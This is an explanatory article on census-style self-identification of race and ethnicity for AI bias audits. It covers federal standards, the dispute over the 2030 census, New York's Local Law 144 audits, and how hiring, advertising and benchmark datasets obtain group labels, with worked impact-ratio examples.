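# Collecting race and ethnicity labels for AI bias audits by census-style self-identification

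## What the census asks and why an audit needs the same information

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. Companies and regulators run such audits on systems that rank job applicants, price loans or pick out patients for extra care. The auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, but the organisation that runs the system often never asked for people's race or ethnicity. The United States census has recorded race since 1790, and for the past half century it has mostly let people choose their own label, a method called self-identification. An auditor who uses this method gets questions that the government has tested on a very large scale and a national population to compare against, but also takes on the problems that the census has never solved.

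### An audit with labels and without them

Suppose a company uses an AI system to read job applications and forward the promising ones to a recruiter. In one month, 500 people apply and the system forwards 220 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every applicant is either White or Black.

| Group label | Applicants | Forwarded | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 300 | 150 | 50% |
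| Black | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Everyone | 500 | 220 | 44% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate in the comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate. Here it is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The system in the example would have had to forward 80 Black applicants, ten more than it did, to reach that threshold.

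This screen is crude because it ignores sample size. If only five Black people had applied, forwarding two of them would give a ratio of 0.80 and forwarding one would give 0.40, so a single decision would determine the result. The guidelines therefore let investigators consider statistical significance as well. For the numbers in the table, a standard test for comparing two proportions gives about a one in a thousand chance of a gap this wide if the system treated both groups alike. This does not prove discrimination, since the two groups of applicants might differ in ways that matter for the job, but it does show the company where to look. An auditor more interested in errors than in outcomes would also compare the share of each group's well-qualified applicants that the system rejected.

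Without the column of group labels, the company knows only that the system forwards 44% of applicants overall, which is true of many different systems. One of them forwards 132 of the 300 White applicants and 88 of the 200 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of exactly 1. Keeping race out of the system's inputs does not solve this problem, because the system can still use features that correlate with race, such as a postcode or the name of a college, and a company without labels cannot tell whether it does.

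### How the census came to let people answer

For most of the census's history, enumerators went door to door and decided each resident's race themselves, often from appearance or local knowledge. This is called observer identification, and its results depended on the government's rules at the time. In 1890, enumerators had to classify people of African descent as black, mulatto, quadroon or octoroon, according to how much of their ancestry was African. Under the 1930 instructions, they recorded anyone of mixed White and Black descent as Negro, however small the Black share, and treated "Mexican" as a separate race, a category that was gone by the next census.

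Self-identification in the census began largely as a side effect of mailed forms, which the Census Bureau adopted to make the count cheaper and reduce interviewer errors. In 1960 the Bureau mailed forms for households to fill in before an enumerator collected them, and in 1970 households in the larger metropolitan areas mailed theirs back. The person filling in the form, rather than an enumerator, now chose the race category.

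The Bureau next added a question about Hispanic origin, which it put to a sample of households in 1970 and to every household from 1980 on. This question was separate from the race question because, as Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) explains, the federal government has long considered Hispanic or Latino identity an ethnicity that people of any race can have. On the 2020 form, the first of the two questions was whether the person was of Hispanic, Latino or Spanish origin. The second was the person's race, with boxes for White, Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, several Asian and Pacific Islander groups, and Some Other Race, a residual category that the law requires the census to offer.

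A third change came in 2000, when people could for the first time mark more than one race. Before that, someone with a Black mother and a White father had to pick one parent's race or write something in. In 2010, 9 million people, or 2.9% of the population, reported two or more races. In 2020 the figure was 33.8 million, or 10.2%, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). Part of the increase was demographic, but the Bureau attributes a substantial share to better question design, coding and processing. The size of each group in an audit may likewise depend on how the audit asks about race and codes the answers.

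One adult usually fills in the census form for everyone in the household, so the labels for the other members are proxy reports rather than self-identification. If nobody in the household responds after repeated attempts, an enumerator may ask a neighbour. The federal rules accept proxy reports, and the 2024 standard applies the same question format whether people answer for themselves or for other household members. Job applicants, by contrast, nearly always answer an auditor's question themselves. The audit's labels and the census totals therefore come from somewhat different procedures even when the wording is identical, and the answers can differ. For example, a father might mark both Black and White for a daughter who marks only Black when asked at work.

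### Statistical Policy Directive No. 15

The categories on the census form follow a government-wide standard, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, or SPD 15. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that coordinates federal statistics, issued it in 1977 and revised it in 1997 and 2024. The standard also covers household surveys and administrative forms, so school registrations and mortgage applications use the same categories.

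According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), the federal standard for race and ethnicity data grew in large measure out of new duties to enforce civil-rights laws. Agencies needed data to monitor equal access to housing, education and employment for groups that had suffered discrimination. The census supplied the denominators for many of these measures, and employers, schools and lenders supplied the numerators, so everyone had to use the same categories. A bias auditor wants to do very similar monitoring of an AI system.

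| Version | Race categories | Hispanic origin | More than one answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | White; Black; Asian or Pacific Islander; American Indian or Alaskan Native | Separate item preferred: of Hispanic origin, or not | No |
| 1997 | White; Black or African American; Asian; American Indian or Alaska Native; Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | Separate question: Hispanic or Latino, or not | Yes, for race |
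| 2024 | White; Black or African American; Asian; American Indian or Alaska Native; Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander; Middle Eastern or North African | Hispanic or Latino is one more category in the same question | Yes, across all seven categories |

These categories are the minimum. An agency may collect more detailed ones if they can be combined into the standard ones. An auditor can do the same, for instance by asking about Vietnamese or Haitian origin where the applicant pool makes it worthwhile.

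In 1997, OMB described its race and ethnicity categories as "a social-political construct" with no anthropological or scientific basis. In its notice of the latest revision (Office of Management and Budget, 2024), it similarly calls them "sociopolitical constructs" and rules out any attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

The separate categories for Asians and Pacific Islanders, for example, came out of an argument about which people belong together and who gets to decide, rather than a discovery about ancestry. During the 1990s review, a committee drawn from more than 30 agencies recommended keeping Native Hawaiians in "Asian or Pacific Islander". Hawaii's congressional delegation and state legislature objected, and about 7,000 people mailed in preprinted postcards. They wanted Native Hawaiians to join the American Indian category, as fellow indigenous peoples. OMB rejected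 both options and split the old category in two.

The census's use of social categories mostly suits an audit. Any unfairness an AI system has learned from past hiring decisions followed social categories, so it makes sense to look for it using those categories. The drawback is that an auditor has no blood test or archive to check whether a label is true.

Letting people mark several races was the most contested change of 1997. Some advocates had asked for a single "multiracial" box. The committee preferred to let people mark every existing category that applied, and most commenters agreed, including many groups that had earlier campaigned for the box. American Indian tribal governments opposed it. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law were receptive but withheld full support until there was a method for tabulating the answers.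 Their concern was reasonable, because an auditor computing selection rates has to decide how to count a person who marks two races, and the form does not settle this.

The committee also adopted two principles that an auditor could copy almost word for word. The first is that respect for individual dignity should guide data collection, with self-identification wherever possible, although the committee accepted that observer identification is sometimes more practical. The second is that nobody should use the standards to decide who is eligible for a federal programme. In an audit, this means that the label is for measuring the system, and neither the system nor the recruiter may ever use it as a reason to pick or reject someone.

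### What the 2024 revision changed

By the 2020 census, the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin were failing many Hispanic respondents. Of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino that year, 43.5%, or more than 23 million, either gave no race or were classified as Some Other Race alone. Many evidently thought they had already answered by marking "Hispanic" and found nothing on the race list that described them. "Some Other Race" is close to useless as a group for enforcing anti-discrimination law or auditing a model.

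After a review that began in 2022 and drew more than 20,000 public comments, OMB adopted the combined question. It asks for race and/or ethnicity in a single question, lists Hispanic or Latino beside the other categories, and lets people mark all that apply. Someone who marks only Hispanic or Latino has given a complete answer and need not add a race. The 1977 directive already let agencies list Hispanic with the races, but each person could have only one entry. Some commenters objected that the new format treats Hispanic as a race and would lead Afro-Latino people to mark only that box. OMB relied on Census Bureau tests that compared the formats, and promised more research on this group.

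The other large change gave people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, who were previously counted as White, their own category. In the example from the start of this section, suppose that 60 of the 300 White applicants have families from Lebanon, Iran or Egypt, and that the system forwarded 18 of them, or 30%. The other 240 White applicants then account for 132 of the 150 forwarded, a rate of 55%. Compared with that rate, the impact ratio for Middle Eastern or North African applicants is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 0.55, and the ratio for Black applicants drops from 0.70 to about 0.64. An audit using the 1997 categories would miss the disparity for Middle Eastern or North African applicants and understate the one for Black applicants.

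OMB also requires agencies to collect more detailed data within the seven categories by default, though they can apply for an exemption where the benefit would not justify the burden or the risk to privacy. For small companies auditing an AI system, the benefit often won't justify collecting this detail, because a group of four applicants is too small to give a usable selection rate and its members may be identifiable.

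### Delay, reversal and a proposal to stop asking

The 2024 standard took effect on March 28, 2024, for new data collections and gave existing ones until March 28, 2029, to comply. The Census Bureau at first moved to adopt it. In a November 2024 notice, the Bureau said it was preparing a new code list for the combined question, which it planned to use in the 2030 census and the American Community Survey, its largest survey, sent to a sample of households every year (Census Bureau, 2024).

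After the administration changed, a White House agency official disclosed in 2025 that the Trump administration was reconsidering the revision. The first Trump administration had also stalled an attempt to update the standard in time for the 2020 census. Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's policy agenda, had called for a thorough review of any changes, out of concern that the new data might serve progressive ends. In September 2025 OMB moved the compliance deadline to September 28, 2029, without giving a reason. It also gave agencies until March 2026 to publish their action plans for changing their forms, an extension of the original deadline, and that March it postponed the deadline again.

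In May 2026, the Bureau cited the latest extension and dropped its plan to revise the American Community Survey in 2027, Michigan Public reported. The survey will therefore keep asking the two questions of the 1997 standard. The trial run for the 2030 census, which the Bureau finished on August 31 in Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina, also used those two questions.

An auditor therefore has to work with two official formats. The 2024 standard is still the government's standard, and some agencies have already changed their surveys to match it, but the population figures an auditor would compare with an applicant pool will still use the old format. Converting old answers to the new format is easier than the reverse. A person who marked Hispanic in one question and Black in the other fits easily into the combined format, but a person who marked only Hispanic or Latino in a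 combined question has given no race that the older tables could use. Middle Eastern or North African answers are easier to convert, because the auditor can count them as White for the comparison and keep them separate for the audit itself.

On September 10, 2026, the Bureau published a proposed rule that would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census form, which shifted the dispute from how to ask to whether to ask. The same document would also exclude noncitizens without a green card from the count used to divide House of Representatives seats among the states, but the Bureau presented the two parts as independent.

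The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) gives constitutional and practical reasons for dropping the questions. It argues that the count exists to apportion seats and should be "colorblind", free of distortion from "questions about immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". The Bureau also expects that a shorter form might persuade more people to respond, and that existing government records could replace some of the questions. The constitutional argument concerns only apportionment. Race may well be immaterial to that, but it matters when checking whether a landlord or a model treats people alike, and the federal government first standardised its race data largely for questions of this kind.

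The federal government would still have race data under the proposal. Contreras notes that the Bureau could keep asking about race in the American Community Survey and use government records for the rest. Civil-rights advocates reply that this would give the government more power to decide what race people are. The Bureau already combines records to determine a person's race when it works with administrative data, but the proposal leaves open whether that method would replace people's own answers in 2030. If it did, the census would move away from self-identification after about sixty years. A record can contain an answer the person once gave, perhaps long ago on a differently worded form, or a clerk's guess.

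Most objections in the public comments concern uses of the data that resemble auditing. The ACLU (2026) argues that the rule would eliminate data needed to enforce the Voting Rights Act and other civil-rights laws. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation that relies on census figures to investigate and win voting-rights cases, expects the proposals together to worsen the undercount of Latinos and make them less visible. The Insights Association, the market researchers' trade body, also warns in *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) of "significant costs and huge risk" for industries that depend on its members' work.

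The objection that is hardest to dismiss comes from the Bureau itself. *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2026) includes a letter from 26 senators that quotes a regulatory filing in which the Bureau concedes that the rule "deteriorates the accuracy" of poverty, unemployment and cancer rates, among others. Accuracy would fall because the Bureau uses the full count to design its sample surveys and adjust their results. The suggested fallback, the American Community Survey, is one of those surveys, so it depends on the count that would lose its race questions. The damage would be worst for small and rural areas, where a sample contains few people.

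Losing the census answers on race would also affect auditors who never ask anyone about race. When an applicant's label is missing, auditors often use the person's surname and address to compute a probability instead. The calculation relies on tables showing the racial make-up of people with a given surname and of residents of a given neighbourhood, and those tables are based on answers to the decennial census. Without new answers in 2030, the surname tables would not be updated.

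The Bureau received nearly 150,000 comments by the deadline, which it had extended from October 13 to November 2. Most opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. An outside analysis of the first 52,424 published comments found that 86% opposed the proposal as a whole. These figures are weak evidence of opinion on the race questions, because the exclusion of noncitizens also drew heavy criticism and people who comment on a federal docket are far from a random sample. The general public is less united. Mandapat's *Counting Race* (2025), an essay for the Pew Research Center, describes Americans as differing over whether the government should ask about race.

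By mid-November 2026 the Bureau had issued no final rule. It must send Congress the list of topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027, and the wording of the questions a year later. Under the Constitution, Congress has the final say over the census. Lawsuits are likely, and the administration that takes office in January 2029 could reverse the decision little more than a year before the count.

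## How AI bias audits get their group labels now

Few organisations that run AI systems ask people their race or ethnicity as a census does. American employers are the main exception, since many ask job applicants about race and sex on a voluntary form to meet federal reporting duties. Elsewhere, auditors take labels from records collected for another purpose, estimate them from surnames and addresses, or leave race out of the audit.

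### Why companies often have no labels

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) is an early account of the problem, based on interviews with 38 practitioners whose job was to test for bias. They came from 26 organisations, most of them for-profit technology companies and most in the United States. In calls of about an hour, they described successful and unsuccessful attempts to use demographic data to check a product. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, mailing lists, LinkedIn searches and referrals, so they probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common each one is.

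Almost every interviewee called access to demographic data a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had age and gender, but few practitioners outside employment, health care and parts of finance had data on race. One person at a social media company said people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

Privacy law was part of the reason. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives extra protection to race as "special category" data, but not to age or gender. Few interviewees thought the law banned collection outright, but legal teams, even in the United States, preferred to avoid the risk. They also followed the principle of collecting only the data a product needs, and it is hard to prove that you need data for a test that may find nothing.

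Lawyers also worried about what the test might reveal. A company that finds a disparity and has no plan to fix it has created evidence for a future lawsuit, which it could have avoided by not having labels. US law requires lenders to collect race for mortgages but nearly bars them from collecting it for most other credit, so compliance teams use inferred labels there. Some of these teams keep the labels and the test away from the engineers who build the models. This makes the test harder to game, but the engineers may never learn how their models affect different groups.

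Other obstacles had little to do with law. Fairness teams had to justify the expense in terms of performance targets that a fairer product might not help meet. Consultants and vendors often couldn't see their clients' data. Managers feared that a company already in trouble over privacy would look worse if it started asking people whether they were Black or White. Users could also be suspicious. When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, the typical reply was "what are you not showing me?" An interviewee in finance reported very low response rates to voluntary surveys.

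Demographic data was easier to get in health care because clinicians already need it for treatment. One team found that a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Part of the cause was a lack of Spanish-language material about the illness. If the team had deleted the language field to treat patients equally, it would have missed this problem, which a Spanish leaflet could help fix.

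These interviews predate the current wave of AI regulation, but a later report led by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, found that missing demographic data remained a challenge even as governments pressed for more bias testing (cited in Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025, *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*). Regulation has gone furthest in hiring, where a government has made bias testing compulsory.

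### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to private employers in the city and to city agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion.

The law defines such a tool broadly, as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, a classification or a recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can override the conclusions people reach. An employer whose managers play the predominant role therefore falls outside the law, as the employment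 law firm Fisher Phillips points out, and employers judge for themselves whether this is the case.

An employer covered by the law must commission an independent auditor. The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of real people the tool has assessed. These records may come from the employer or from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few for a statistically significant result, the auditor may instead use test data, which can be almost any other data.

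Next, the auditor groups people by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black women, for example, are a separate group. The categories are the ones larger employers already use in their annual report to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The city's guidance does not let auditors fill gaps with inferred labels. Auditors must leave people whose group is unknown out of the calculation and state how many there were.

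For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The median may not match the cutoff a recruiter uses. Suppose a tool scores 100 White and 100 Black applicants and 50 of each score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications, 15 from White applicants and 5 from Black applicants, the impact ratio for having an application read is 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33.

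Finally, the employer posts a summary of the results on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool. The tool needs a new audit every year. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied once it publishes that number, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

### How many labels are missing from the audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year searching for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 separate audits. For 83% of the audits, the report said that race or sex was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several audits, far more people lacked a label than had one.

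Gerchick and colleagues asked how far a group's selection rate would move if everyone without a label belonged to that group. If *a* applicants are labeled as members of the group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants have no label, the group's true rate lies between s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x). Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

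The company's system in the previous section forwarded 150 of 300 White applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.70. If another 100 applicants left the race question blank and all of them were Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 23% (70 / 300, if none of them were forwarded) to 57% (170 / 300, if all of them were). With the White rate still at 50%, the impact ratio would be between 0.47 and 1.13.

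The method is deliberately extreme, and it ignores how the system treated the people without labels, which a company knows. Suppose the system forwarded 44 of the 100. In the worst case for Black applicants, all 56 rejected people were Black and all 44 forwarded people were White. The best case is the reverse. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate then ranges from 0.48 to 1.11, which is hardly any narrower than before. With one applicant in six unlabelled, the company cannot rule out either a severe disadvantage or a small advantage for Black applicants without assuming something about who left the question blank.

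In the published audits that reported how many labels were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption about the unlabelled applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants had the same racial and gender mix as the labelled ones, the figure was 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, but nobody has checked it, and it would be wrong if people who expect discrimination are more likely to leave the question blank.

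These audits work worst for small groups. The law lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often did so for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. When auditors included these groups, the groups were often so small that a few missing labels could have moved the ratio to almost any value.

Even with the missing people left out, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios appeared when the auditor split people by race, or by race and sex together. An audit that used only sex labels, which most companies find easy to get, would have missed them.

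Some audits were uninformative for other reasons. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another, every group had the same selection rate. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the law's definition and divides by the highest rate. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants had no label, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

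### An audit of four million applications

A much larger audit, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), also relied on what applicants had reported about themselves. The researchers obtained about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened applicants by how they played a set of online games. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022 and went to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data contained no names, so the researchers could not use names to infer race. Pymetrics had no veto over their findings.

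Only 40% of applicants had reported their race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and some had already asked on their own forms. Gender was missing for 52% of applicants and country for 54%, not far below the 60% for race. Since few people object to naming their country, most of the missing race labels probably belong to people pymetrics never asked. If so, persuading employers to allow the question would help much more than rewording it.

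When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the labelled applications, the software recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. They also analysed each position separately, as US guidelines on discrimination do. Among positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even after a correction for multiple tests. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. An average over many employers can hide this adverse impact because positions that favour a group offset those that disadvantage it. Local Law 144 still lets auditors pool data this way.

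Bommasani and colleagues expect that their results understate adverse impact, because they didn't count unlabelled applicants or test positions with too few labels. They could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. Their expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected. It is less certain for the share of positions with a problem, since the untested positions could be better or worse than the tested ones.

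Pymetrics offered applicants around the world the US government's racial categories plus "Other". Many of those who gave a country lived in India, the United Kingdom or Australia, where people may not recognise themselves in categories written for the United States.

### Who checks the audits

Few bias audits have been published under Local Law 144. For Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. Of the 267 employers with open jobs within the law's scope, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a problem Wright and colleagues called "null compliance."

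The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). He criticised how the department handled complaints and found errors in its checks on employers. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations where an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to complain, so a system that relies on complaints will find few cases.

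Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department has since acquired more money and staff, and a research division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* warned companies to expect more aggressive investigations, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools.

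Stricter enforcement should produce more audits but not necessarily more labels, because an audit can leave out any number of people whose group is unknown and still comply, as long as it states how many.

### Platforms that ask and auditors who cannot

Social networks and advertising platforms have no federal reporting form to build on, and many avoid asking about race when people sign up. LinkedIn, however, gives US members an optional form on which they can report their race or ethnicity, gender, disability and other characteristics. In 2022 Instagram, which Meta owns, began showing some US users an optional survey on race and ethnicity, run by the polling company YouGov. Meta had outside research institutions hold the encrypted answers in pieces, so that it could measure differences between groups without seeing any one user's answers.

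Both companies still rely on inference for some purposes. LinkedIn has inferred gender from first names and age from graduation dates. In 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice lawsuit and agreed to reduce bias in how it delivers housing, job and credit advertisements. The system it built to do this estimates the racial make-up of an advertisement's audience from names and locations, as Imana and colleagues describe. Users who answer a survey about race therefore cannot be sure that the advertising system uses their answers.

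Outside auditors can't see the self-identified labels, so many use voter files. In a few US states, these public lists of registered voters include race, usually as the voter gave it on the registration form. Florida's form lists Hispanic alongside the races, while North Carolina's has a separate question about Hispanic ethnicity, as the 2020 census did. Both forms are designed for a single choice of race and include a multiracial option, the approach federal officials rejected in 1997.

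Auditors need a workaround to use these labels, because an advertising platform reports how many people in each region saw an advertisement but not their race. In a 2019 audit of Facebook, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues uploaded a list that contained only Black voters from some parts of North Carolina and only White voters from others, so they could infer a viewer's race from the viewer's region. They then repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case people in one region used Facebook more.

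The auditors also ran different ads at the same time, all targeted at the same audience. A single ad can reach more White people for reasons unrelated to the platform's algorithm, such as who happens to be online or how much other advertisers are bidding for them. Those conditions affect all the ads alike, so a difference in who sees each ad points to the algorithm. With identical targeting, Facebook delivered ads for lumber industry jobs to an audience that was 72% White, and ads for taxi jobs to one that was 75% Black. The audit needed only public labels and an advertising budget, and it helped prompt the Justice Department's lawsuit.

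Voter files leave out everyone who isn't registered, and the platform may fail to match a registered voter to an account. A label can also be decades old. The greatest limitation is that most states don't record race. Imana and colleagues simulated campaigns in which an auditor infers race instead. Errors in the inferred labels mixed the groups together and could hide a real difference in delivery, especially when the audience or the difference was small. They developed a correction that detects some of the differences that would otherwise be missed, but it requires an estimate of the error rate, which requires a population whose labels are already known.

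### Datasets whose subjects described themselves

A developer can avoid missing labels by recruiting people and asking their race and ethnicity before testing begins. This works for checking a face detector or a chatbot before deployment. It cannot show how a deployed system treats its users, who may differ from the people recruited.

Meta's Casual Conversations v2, released in 2023, contains 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in seven countries, including Brazil, India, Vietnam and the United States. Participants reported their own age, gender, language, location, disability status and physical features. Annotators labelled their skin tone from the videos, but nobody recorded race. A single race question would have been hard to write for countries with such different histories, and skin tone may be more useful for auditing systems that analyze video. In tests on the first version of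 the dataset, leading deepfake detectors worked less well on people with darker skin. But skin tone can't stand in for race in an audit of hiring or lending, where a light-skinned Black applicant may face discrimination because of a name or an address.

Sony took more care over consent in its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in 2025. The benchmark's 10,318 photographs depict 1,981 people from 81 countries or territories. Sony paid the participants, who can withdraw their consent and have their images removed. They reported their ancestry by region of the world instead of their race, and could give more than one region. They also reported their nationality and pronouns.

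The researchers used these labels to find several problems. Some models were less accurate for people who used "she/her" pronouns, partly because their hairstyles varied more, and developers could correct that part of the gap with better training images. When the researchers asked the image-description model BLIP-2 about crimes that the people in the photographs had supposedly committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. Ancestry is not quite the same as the race and ethnicity that the census asks about. A White South African and a Black South African might both answer "Africa", the first thinking of the past three centuries of family history and the second of a much longer period.

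PRISM, a dataset from 2024, links 1,500 people born in 75 countries to their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and their ratings of the replies. Participants described their ethnicity in their own words and could name as many backgrounds as they liked, and their answers were later sorted into broader groups. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and chose part of the sample to match the census populations of the United States and the United Kingdom. The models' ranking depended on which participants' ratings were counted, so a company that tests chatbots on people from one country may pick a model that people elsewhere like less.

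### How close current practice comes to the census

The census asks people to report their own race and ethnicity, lets them mark several races, uses standard categories, and tries to reach everyone who does not reply. AI audits usually do only part of this.

| Source of labels | Who gives the label | Race or ethnicity | How far it follows census practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 audits | Usually the applicant, on a voluntary form | Federal employment categories, with one group for people of two or more races | Close on categories, but people without a label drop out |
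| Pymetrics data | The applicant, if the employer allowed the question | US government categories plus "Other" | Close on categories, but about 60% have no race label |
| LinkedIn and Meta | The user, by choice | Optional question for US users | Self-identification, but far from a full count, and outside auditors cannot use the answers |
| Voter-file audits | Usually the voter, when registering | The state's own list, with a multiracial option | Partial: one choice of race, registered voters only, and few states |
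| Casual Conversations v2 | The participant, except for skin tone | Not recorded | Little, apart from self-reported age and gender |
| FHIBE | The participant | Ancestry by world region, several answers allowed | Similar method, but a different concept |
| PRISM | The participant | Free description, grouped by researchers | Self-identification without fixed boxes; part of the sample matched to census populations |

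## Deciding whether self-identification measures the right thing

Sony's FHIBE recorded people's ancestry, Casual Conversations v2 recorded their skin tone, and American hiring forms record which box an applicant ticks. People call all of these "race", but the measures can classify the same person differently. The sociologist Wendy Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, distinguishes six such measures. They could differ, for example, for a hypothetical job applicant called Daniel Reyes, born in Chicago to parents from the Philippines, where Spanish surnames are common.

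| Dimension | How to measure it | Result for Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question with no fixed options | Filipino American |
| Self-classification | The box he ticks on a form | Asian |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement, from his looks or from cues such as name and accent | Hispanic to a recruiter who reads his name, Asian to one who meets him |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Hispanic |
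| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and facial features | Medium-brown skin |
| Racial ancestry | Family history or a genetic test | Mostly Filipino, with a Spanish great-grandfather |

Census-style questions measure self-classification. Roth warns that which dimension of race researchers measure can significantly change what they find about inequality. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) applies Roth's account to AI and advises researchers to match the measure to the outcome. For example, it lists disease rates under self-classification, but workplace and housing discrimination under observed race. It argues that a mismatched measure can understate a disparity.

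### A résumé screener and a credit model

A résumé screener that learned from recruiters who passed over applicants whose names they associated with Black people may do the same. In that case, the relevant group is the one a reader would guess from the name. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

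The label that fits this risk is the race or ethnicity observers infer from the name alone. Suppose a company tests a screener on 300 applicants who marked White and 200 who marked Black, and asks a panel to judge each applicant's race from the name.

| Applicant's own answer | Panel read the name as Black | Panel did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12 of 60 forwarded (20%) | 70 of 140 (50%) | 82 of 200 (41%) |
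| White | 4 of 20 forwarded (20%) | 146 of 280 (52%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Based on the applicants' own answers, the impact ratio is 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold. The screener forwarded 16 of the 80 applicants whose names the panel read as Black and 216 of the other 420, an impact ratio of about 0.39. Self-identification hides most of the disparity here because a reader can't infer race from most Black applicants' names.

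The applicants' own answers are still useful because a screener can also penalise a postcode or a college. That would hurt Black applicants whatever their names, and the rates would then differ between the rows of the table instead of the columns. An auditor with access to the screener can also submit the same résumé under different names, which requires no labels for real applicants but detects only the effect of the name.

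With a credit model that uses neighbourhood data, nobody has to perceive the borrower at all. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe segregation as a cycle. Society assigns people to racial categories and sorts them into different places, those places offer unequal chances, and the unequal results then reinforce the categories. A basic measure of how far apart Black and White residents live is the dissimilarity index:

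D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

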